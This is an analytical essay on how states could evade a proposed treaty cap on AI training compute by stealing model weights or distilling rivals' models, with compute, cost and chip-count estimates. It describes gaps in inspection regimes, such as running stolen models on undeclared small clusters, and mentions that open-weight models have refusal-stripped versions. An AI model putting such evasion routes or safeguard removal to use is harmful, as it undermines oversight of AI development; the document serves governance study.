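# Weight theft and distillation as ways around limits on AI training compute

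## What a limit on training compute checks, and how a copied model escapes it

A limit on training compute forbids anyone from using more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several researchers have proposed such a limit as the core of an international treaty, with the United States and China as its most important parties, to halt the development of AI systems that would outperform people at every mental task. Inspectors could check compliance because the operations run on scarce and expensive chips, which they can find and count. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without doing the training.

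A state can get around a limit on training compute by stealing a rival's model weights or by training its own model on the answers of a rival's better one. Either way, it gains capability without doing all the training that would otherwise be needed, and inspectors who look only for large training runs may find nothing wrong.

### How developers make a model and run it

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or sometimes trillions of numbers that training sets. Training feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and anyone who has them can store and copy them like any other data.

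Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform to make a model. A compute cap is the most training compute that a treaty allows for a single model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by twenty-four zeros.

The first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model, which has learned a great deal from its data but has not yet been adapted to particular tasks. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

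Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word, and each token requires arithmetic. Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, and the number of these active parameters determines how much arithmetic is needed. Most users don't have the weights and instead send requests to a provider, the company that runs the model and sells access. The provider usually wraps the model in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run.

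Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers use it legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It matters to a treaty because a developer can also use someone else's model as the teacher. This requires only the teacher's answers, which its provider sells.

### Why treaty drafts count operations

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose capping the number of operations used to train a model. They would rather cap capability, but they chose operations because nobody can yet say before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.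 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft opens with this view. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Compute is also easier to inspect than the other ingredients, data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that because chips are physical, they are easier to place under controls that another state can verify. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print them.

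*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers alternatives to counting compute. It concludes that electrical power has too many other uses, and that stored data and algorithms take up too little space. Model weights are stored data, and the small size that makes them a poor thing to count also makes them easy to steal.

Training compute is only an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a fixed cap would allow models that would have needed 27 times the capped amount of compute when the cap was set. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs.

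### The caps in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, and the state must report all the training code and data. Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither approval nor a report. Post-training has a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP. This cap is the most relevant limit for stolen models, because the draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement entered into force as post-training.

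By 2025, developers had already trained models above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. They set the cap low to leave room for better algorithms, and they call their figures guesses that need more study. The draft does not try to recall the older models, because too many of the weights are already public. It lets people keep using them and tries only to prevent large modifications.

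Any cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), must be housed in a declared data centre, a site whose chips the state has reported to the treaty's inspectors. The table gives the number of days clusters of different sizes need to reach each limit. It uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed, with half of the theoretical maximum achieved in practice. The middle column is ten times the first.

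| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Days to 10²³ FLOP (post-training cap) | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP (training cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 117 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 |

The line is drawn at sixteen chips partly because that many would take two years to train a forbidden model. But the same sixteen reach the post-training cap in about ten weeks, so a state with a copied model could use its whole post-training allowance on hardware it never had to declare. Doing this without reporting it would break the duty to report runs above 10²² FLOP, but no inspector would be on site. Memory may be an obstacle, since sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes in total and post-training a very large model can need more.

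### What inspectors would verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the checks that such a treaty needs. First, inspectors need to know where the chips are. They can visit sites, count chips and install cameras, or future chips could prove their rough location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world. Next, inspectors need to confirm that the chips they know of are not being used for a large training run. Operators would keep a register of what their chips did, and a verifier would re-run a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust. Inspectors could also limit the data connections between groups of chips, which hampers training far more than it hampers running a text model. Finally, states may want certified evaluations of the models themselves, in which each side can be sure that the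 other has presented the right model and that nobody steals its weights.

The check on training amounts to a piece of bookkeeping. Let K be the number of operations that the known chips could have performed in a period, V the number that the verifier has confirmed as something permitted, and T the cap. The chips are in the clear if

K − V < T.

A site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days, so over a thirty-day period the verifier must account for at least 61 per cent of the chips' time. The share rises to 96 per cent at 10,000 chips and 99.6 per cent at 100,000. A real regime would also have to add up the unaccounted time at different sites, because a state could spread one run across several.

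Verifying rules about data-centre computations is demanding, and the tools are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not do it today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews and whistleblowers. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until much more research is done.

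Even if all of it worked perfectly, a stolen file would add nothing to K, V or T, which all refer to operations performed in the period under inspection. Somebody else performed the operations that trained the model, possibly years before and possibly legally. A model is trained once and can then be copied without limit, so an inspector who has shown that no forbidden run took place has learned nothing about who holds the results of earlier runs. Certified evaluations do not help either, because a state submits only the models it admits to having.

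A copied model needs chips to run on, but the draft permits inference on existing models in declared data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the same proposal, Scher (2025) names the difficulty of telling benign from dangerous AI activity as one of the main problems of verification.

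### What the proposals provide for stolen and copied models

None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft treaty deals with weight theft or mentions distillation, though some provisions are related. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and when the treaty's technical body tests a model, other states get no access to the model without its owner's consent. A list of immediate steps open to governments includes better security for AI projects. The commentary also raises the possibility of barring states outside the treaty from using AI models over the internet. It presents this as a further restriction on those states and does not discuss distillation, but the ban would make it harder for them to distil a provider's models.

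The omission follows from when Scher and colleagues want the world to stop, which is before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. If such a model already exists, they write, governments must control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence much, so they would let people keep running them. An assessor has to make that judgement again for the models that exist when a treaty is signed, and the more capable those models are, the more a thief gains by copying them.

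Many policy goals require monitoring every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think a promising way to do this is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a data centre, and then monitor that data centre. This approach would not cover a copy that got out. They list protecting the weights among the work that must start early. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says that monitoring every copy may be possible if developers can keep the weights safe in a small number of places.

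The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues describes model weights as the most sensitive thing inspectors would handle, because owning them directly brings economic and perhaps eventually strategic benefits. Those benefits are also a reason to steal them. However, the paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for months, so a state running a stolen model on a modest cluster would mostly fall outside its scope. The researchers concede that a leading model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. They see some hope in two of their six layers, security features built into the chips, and devices that tap the traffic between chips. These might show that a model's weights stay encrypted and can be unlocked only on other monitored chips. Whistleblowers and interviews would help less because so few people need to know about the operation, and power meters would be unreliable because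 a small operation fits within their margin of error.

The Oxford report lists data-centric distillation among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models. Its further verification mechanisms include a registry of models and a way of attesting a model's fingerprint, both of which concern possessing a model rather than training one. But these proposals mostly treat copying as a risk of inspection, in which foreign inspectors might copy an honest state's secrets. They address copying as a way around the cap much less.

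### Exact and approximate copies

Theft and distillation get past the cap differently, and a drafter who lumps them together will write the wrong rule for one of them.

A thief who takes the complete weights has an exact copy of the model, which can do whatever the original could do on the day of the theft, including things its owner had not noticed. The copy needs no further training or contact with the provider. MIRI notes that no current defence stops a determined attacker who holds the weights from bypassing the safeguards the developer trained into the model. The thief does not automatically get the harness or the engineers who know how to run the model well.

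Distillation gives an approximate copy. The student has different weights and may have a different design. It learns only from the answers its makers collected, so it can come close to the teacher on the kinds of task they asked about and fall well short on others. Training the student also takes compute, so the cap applies to it, at least on paper. MIRI's draft allows up to 10²⁴ FLOP for a student trained from scratch and up to 10²³ for one that starts from an open-weight model older than the agreement. The student's makers don't have to tell anyone about a run below 10²² FLOP. Above that, inspectors see the training data and might well notice a large body of text generated by a rival's model. They also check that the run uses only approved techniques, so the parties could keep distillation from foreign models off the approved list.

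The harder problem with distillation is that it makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP rests on a guess about how capable a model trained with that many operations will be, and the guess assumes that the counted operations produced the capability. A student model also benefits from its teacher's training, which perhaps used a hundred times more compute, but none of that compute is included in the student's total. To an assessor, distillation therefore resembles a sudden improvement in algorithms that is available only to those who can query a capable teacher model.

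Theft may leave traces on the provider's networks or among its staff, while distillation leaves requests in the provider's records. The first sign of either appears outside the places where the treaty's inspectors work. A state can also combine the two by distilling a stolen model, in which case no provider has a record of the requests.

Whether any of this defeats a treaty depends on how much the state gains and how many chips it still needs. The gain from theft is how far the stolen model surpasses the state's own best model, and the gain from distillation is how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires. The state still needs chips to run the copy usefully, to improve it, or to train the student, and inspectors may detect the effort if it requires tens of thousands of them. A pause also affects the gain, because a stolen model normally goes out of date as its owner trains better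 ones, and a treaty that stops the owner also stops that decline. An assessor needs these estimates to choose sensibly among the available measures, which include guarding weights, reading query records, setting rules on publication and inspecting inference, because each has drawbacks that a small gain would not justify.

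## Estimating what stolen weights give their new owner

A stolen copy of a model's weights can do whatever the original could, and many outsiders have run other people's models well. But the weights give the thief very little help in making the next model, because most of the knowledge needed to make a better one isn't in the file. An estimate of what the thief gains should therefore treat using a model separately from making one.

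### What the file holds and what it lacks

A thief can bypass the safeguards trained into a model, and people already do this routinely with open-weight models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for such versions.

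According to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, the weights also reveal the model's design, but not much else about how its developer made it. To run the model, the new owner needs serving software, which spreads the weights over many chips and passes requests through them. Most practical work also requires a harness. To make a successor, the owner needs training data, training code, and people who know which training recipes work.

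A thief who has only the weights may find them hard to use. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor guesses that engineers who had only the named arrays of numbers would need between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The contributor also recalls that it took a decent-sized effort to get Gemma, Google's open-weight model, working properly, even with a paper describing the design and a faulty implementation to start from. But others in the thread think that a thief who could reach the weights could very likely reach part of the code too, and Banerjee expects the same. These are informal guesses, but a treaty drafter would be unwise to assume that a thief would get only the weights.

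### The training a thief avoids

The easiest part of the gain to quantify is the training that the thief doesn't have to do. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that maintains large public databases on training compute, still named the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

Converting operations into chip time requires an assumption about how fast chips work in practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's speed on paper as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, in 8-bit arithmetic. The chip is about half as fast in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that developers have often used for training. Chips also spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is 40 per cent of the 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations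 per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the training takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days.

That is 100,000 chips working for about 145 days. MIRI's draft assumes about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip, which cuts the time to 58 days. The table applies both speeds to clusters of different sizes. The largest matches Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and the smallest is the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside a declared data centre.

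| H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | Time at 10¹⁵ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,740,000 | 8 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 16 years |
| 16 | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

The compute figure is uncertain because many developers don't publish enough to calculate it. Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and when it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used firmer evidence for Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, estimating 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from xAI's hardware, training time and public statements. The largest training runs of 2026 may use much more compute than either model did. Epoch finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that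 trend, a model one year newer than Grok 4 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about two years on 100,000 chips at the slower speed.

The thief also avoids the work that comes before the final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies spend a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training recipes work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a long and costly run. The 14.5 million chip-days do not include the compute spent on them.

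The final run would cost about $680 million at $1.95 per H100-hour, the middle of the range that Epoch assumes for Anthropic's rented chips in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Under a treaty, however, saving this money matters less to the new owner than getting the result of a run that inspectors would have noticed.

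Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a reason to value the copy less. He considers a future in which training compute stays near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while developers use far more compute for inference. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, and the thief would still have to pay for inference. Training compute hasn't stayed near that level, since Grok 4 took about 24 times as much as Epoch estimates for GPT-4, but a thief does still have to pay for inference. Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by ten is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If the original owner uses 100 times as much inference on a problem as the thief can, the owner's advantage is like having used about 25 times as much pre-training. Ord warns against relying too heavily on this formula, and the effect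 varies a great deal between tasks. Even so, the same weights are worth less to a state with few chips.

### How much of a score comes from the harness

Benchmark scores usually measure a model together with the software around it, called a harness. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, show how much the harness can affect the score. The player has to work out the rules and goal of each game without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026.

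The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes during earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The table lists the scores at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The last column divides the second score by the first.

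| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 1.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the better one, the Provider Adapter.

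OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later tests of Astra were consistent with its explanation.

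These scores don't show that a thief without OpenAI's software would get about 63 per cent of Astra. Even on this one benchmark with this one model, the ratio between the harnesses' scores ranges from 1.6 to 5.6 depending only on the reasoning effort. The higher scores are also too close to 100 per cent to show how much more the better harness might have improved the model's results on harder games. And because the games are long and a player has to remember what it has learned, a harness that loses the model's reasoning lowers scores far more here than it would on a task the model finishes in a single answer.

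A thief is also better placed than ARC Prize was. OpenAI hides Astra's reasoning from its customers, but someone who runs the weights can see and keep everything the model generates. OpenAI has publicly explained why both features help. The new owner would still have to reproduce the format in which the model learned to use its past reasoning, and might do it badly at first. The results are best read as a warning that a state may underestimate a stolen model if it tests it in a crude harness, and that an inspector may make the same mistake with a rival's model.

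### What outsiders have done with other people's weights

The closest evidence on how well a thief could run a stolen model comes from organizations that run open-weight models they didn't develop. In May 2025 LMSYS, a group behind the free serving software SGLang, ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each group of eight chips, nearly the throughput DeepSeek had reported for its own service. LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged its customers. DeepSeek's price may have included a profit, so this doesn't show that LMSYS ran the model more cheaply than DeepSeek did.

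Outsiders have also adapted to worse chips. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Each group of chips produced 5,700 output tokens per second, with longer inputs than in the H100 test. By April 2026 the free software could both serve and train DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). That probably required information from DeepSeek in advance, so it is weaker evidence of what a thief could do unaided. Outsiders also host very large models. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* offers access to a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed.

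These figures measure speed, but a model can run fast and still give worse answers than it should. Moonshot AI found that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across outside providers, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* offers a test that lets customers compare them. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that releasing a model is "only half the battle" and that the other half is making sure it runs correctly elsewhere. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such fault, which an engineer found when running K2 on vLLM, a different serving program, and trying to match Moonshot's near-perfect results at calling outside tools. An updated chat template, the format that lays out a conversation as text for the model to read, fixed the problem without any change to the weights.

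Faults like this are small and fixable, but they affect tool use, which matters a great deal for long, independent work. A thief may find them harder to fix than Moonshot's partners did. The developer of an open-weight model wants outsiders to succeed, so it publishes instructions and corrects mistakes. A thief doesn't get that help, though the general serving software is free to anyone. The thief can compare the copy's answers with those of the provider's version if the model is already on sale, but may have nothing to compare an unreleased model against.

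The other evidence comes from leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers approved case by case. Within weeks someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. The models had 7 to 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model, and reported that forum members claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

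In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. VentureBeat reported that, according to Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model, compressed by storing its weights less precisely. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder reported that in most early user tests Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model. In some it also beat Mistral Medium, whose weights Mistral had not released. Users therefore got good results from a compressed copy without the developer's help, though their tests were informal.

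In both cases the developer had already prepared the files for outside use and given them to outsiders, and neither case involved a break-in. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so nobody has yet been able to study openly how well a state runs a stolen leading model.

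### Whether theft brings parity

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for securing AI systems, argues that an adversary with stolen weights could replicate the model's capabilities without doing the research behind it, and could erase years of technological advantage. This is roughly right about the use of that one model, but it goes too far as a claim about the two countries' AI programmes. A state with enough chips and competent engineers should expect a copy to perform close to the original, after some delay while it fixes the serving software and the harness.

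How much the theft adds also depends on what models the state could have used anyway. Banerjee points out that a leading model's weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If these company-reported results are even roughly right, a state that steals a model already on sale gains much less than the enormous training run it avoids would suggest, because it could have downloaded a model nearly as good for free.

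The main reply to the claim of parity is that the victim's lead lies in tacit knowledge, the skill people build up through practice and never fully write down. Differences between developers offer some evidence for this. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but observers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. If a rich company with plenty of chips can fall short because it lacks know-how, a state with stolen weights might too when it tries to train a successor.

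But tacit knowledge protects the victim less than this suggests, because the know-how needed to run a model well is now largely public. Banerjee also gives two cases in which the weights could help the thief make further progress. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief may be able to get some of the developer's technical secrets by questioning the copy. And an unreleased model might speed up AI research. Banerjee's hypothetical model makes its owner's research five times faster, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. An assessor should therefore count the theft of such a model as a much larger loss than the theft of one already on sale, even if both took the same training compute.

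A treaty weakens the tacit-knowledge argument further, because the victim's engineers can't use their know-how to train a better model while the cap holds.

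## Calculating the chips needed to run a stolen model

Running a stolen model requires chips, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Published serving records suggest that a thousand chips could run roughly 20,000 copies of a large model on short tasks. On long tasks, a thousand of Nvidia's newer chips could run about 28,000 copies, but a thousand from its previous generation might run only 700. An assessor can estimate these figures from a few facts about the model and the chips, though the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

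A copy here means one agent or one conversation at work. Many copies can share a single set of weights in memory.

### Holding the weights in memory

The memory needed for the weights is

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter.

A parameter is one weight. It takes one byte at 8-bit precision. Using 4-bit precision halves that but can make the model slightly worse. All the weights have to be in memory, including those the model doesn't use for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 671 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes in a standard server with eight H100s.

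Newer models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 35 H100s at one byte per weight, or 18 at half a byte. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX*, a set of serving tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s, the generation after the H100. They believe Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are in the same size range.

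MIRI's draft would leave sixteen H100s undeclared. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold K3 even at half a byte per weight. They could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and would need about 800 gigabytes at that precision. But the draft defines the threshold by computing power, and SemiAnalysis reports that memory per chip has grown from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the GB300. If the threshold is meant to restrict running stolen models, it should limit memory as well.

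### Why chips write more slowly than their arithmetic allows

Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At the H100's rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, one chip could generate nearly 27,000 tokens per second. In DeepSeek's own service, chips with the same rated speed each generated 1,850 tokens per second, or 7 per cent of that. This estimate leaves out the arithmetic the model does on earlier text. Including it would raise the share of the chips' capacity in use, but they would still be far below their limit.

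The main reason for the gap is that a chip has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and uses all its weights for every token. The chip can fetch weights and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed).

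Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its memory. Batch size is the number of copies of the model for which the chip generates a token in the same pass. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. The arithmetic for one copy takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so adding copies adds almost no time at first. With about 300 copies, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and the chip generates about 300 tokens in the time it takes to generate one for a single copy.

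Models that use only some of their weights for each token need much larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and picks 8 out of 256 in each layer, or one in 32. Different copies pick different experts. If they pick at random, the share of the expert weights that the chips must fetch for a batch of b copies is, on Erdil's formula,

1 − (1 − 1/32)ᵇ.

This share is 3 per cent for one copy, 64 per cent for 32 copies and 96 per cent for 100. As copies are added, the chips soon fetch nearly all 671 billion weights, but each token still needs arithmetic for only 37 billion. Fetching and arithmetic therefore take equal time only when about 5,400 copies share the weights. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that such a model needs significantly more users to reach the same economy of scale. DeepSeek spreads one set of weights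 over 144 chips to get a large enough batch. A thief who runs only a few copies will therefore get much less out of each chip.

Long contexts cause a further problem. The context is everything a copy has read and written so far, and the chips store intermediate results for it so that they don't have to process it again at every token. This store, the key-value cache, takes

cache per copy = bytes per token of context × context length.

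The number of bytes of cache per token depends on the model's design, and DeepSeek's models compress the cache heavily. Copies can share the weights, but each needs its own cache except where their contexts begin with the same text. When Quilici and colleagues ran V4 Pro, eight B200s had room for about 22 million tokens of cache, and eight B300s had room for 43 million. The B300 has only one and a half times as much memory, but the weights take up the same amount on both, so the space left over roughly doubles. They ran 196 sessions at once on the B200s and 384 on the B300s, or about 112,000 tokens of cache per session on either.

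### From DeepSeek's service to a larger model

Once an assessor knows how fast a chip writes in practice, the number of copies follows:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for its whole service over 24 hours in February 2025. The service ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Each eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the same rate. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At 20 tokens per second per copy, each chip ran about 92 copies at once.

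That rate covers only the chips generating output. DeepSeek used other chips to process users' input, and demand varied over the day. Over the full 24 hours, the service generated 168 billion tokens on an average of 1,814 chips, or 1,072 tokens per second per chip, enough to run 54 copies. This figure is better for estimating how many chips a thief would need in total, because the stolen copies would also have to process input. DeepSeek estimated that renting all the chips cost $87,072 for the day, so each copy cost about a dollar a day to run.

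A leading model of 2026 probably uses more parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3 did. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, about 3 per cent, and the same share of a model of K3's size would be 86 billion. Take a hypothetical stolen model with 100 billion active parameters. If output per chip falls in proportion to the active parameters, DeepSeek's rates become 685 tokens per second for writing chips alone and 397 for the whole service. With 1,000 chips and 20 tokens per second for each copy, the whole-service rate gives

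1,000 × 397 ÷ 20 ≈ 20,000 copies.

Scaling by active parameters alone is crude because it ignores the cache's design and the model's total size, which affects how much memory is left for the cache.

According to vLLM, outsiders have also reached 2,200 tokens per second per chip on H200s, which have more and faster memory than the H100s LMSYS used. A state doesn't need Nvidia's chips to run the model. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek's model on Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 120 copies per chip at 20 tokens per second each. This is Huawei's own measurement, but it suggests that an inspector who counts only Nvidia chips could miss a large share of a state's capacity.

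### Long contexts and older chips

DeepSeek's users had conversations with an average context of about 5,000 tokens, which is short by the standards of 2026. An agent that works for hours on a software project uses a much longer context. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of V4 Pro, which replay real coding sessions, the median input per request was 88,000 tokens.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes another such benchmark, which measures how a system performs as more agents use it at once. The recorded sessions have an average input of about 27,000 tokens and include pauses while the agents' tools run. NVIDIA reports that in the first round, with V4 Pro, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4. It says the required speed was 30 tokens per second, although another NVIDIA post gives the speed levels as 20 and 60. Scaled to 100 billion active parameters,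 the results become about 28 and 0.7 agents per chip. The table lists these beside the figures from DeepSeek's service.

| Basis for the estimate | Copies per chip | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, short contexts, writing chips only | 34 | 34,000 | 340,000 | 3.4 million |
| H800, short contexts, whole service | 20 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| GB300, long contexts | 28 | 28,000 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
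| H200, long contexts | 0.7 | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |

The H200 is newer than the H800 and has more memory, so its low figure comes largely from the harder workload. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains that the H200 lacks the memory to serve many long sessions at once. Moving part of the cache to slower memory makes room for more users but causes unreasonable delays as their number grows.

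Even so, the fortyfold gap between the H200 and the GB300 probably overstates the difference between the chips themselves. NVIDIA has an interest in making its newer product look good, and software accounts for part of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes much of the older generation's trouble with that model to software that nobody had yet tuned. A determined state could tune the software itself.

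The gap also depends on how fast each copy has to generate tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* give results for an older model on three chips. The figures appear to include input tokens as well as output tokens, so they are useful only for comparing the chips.

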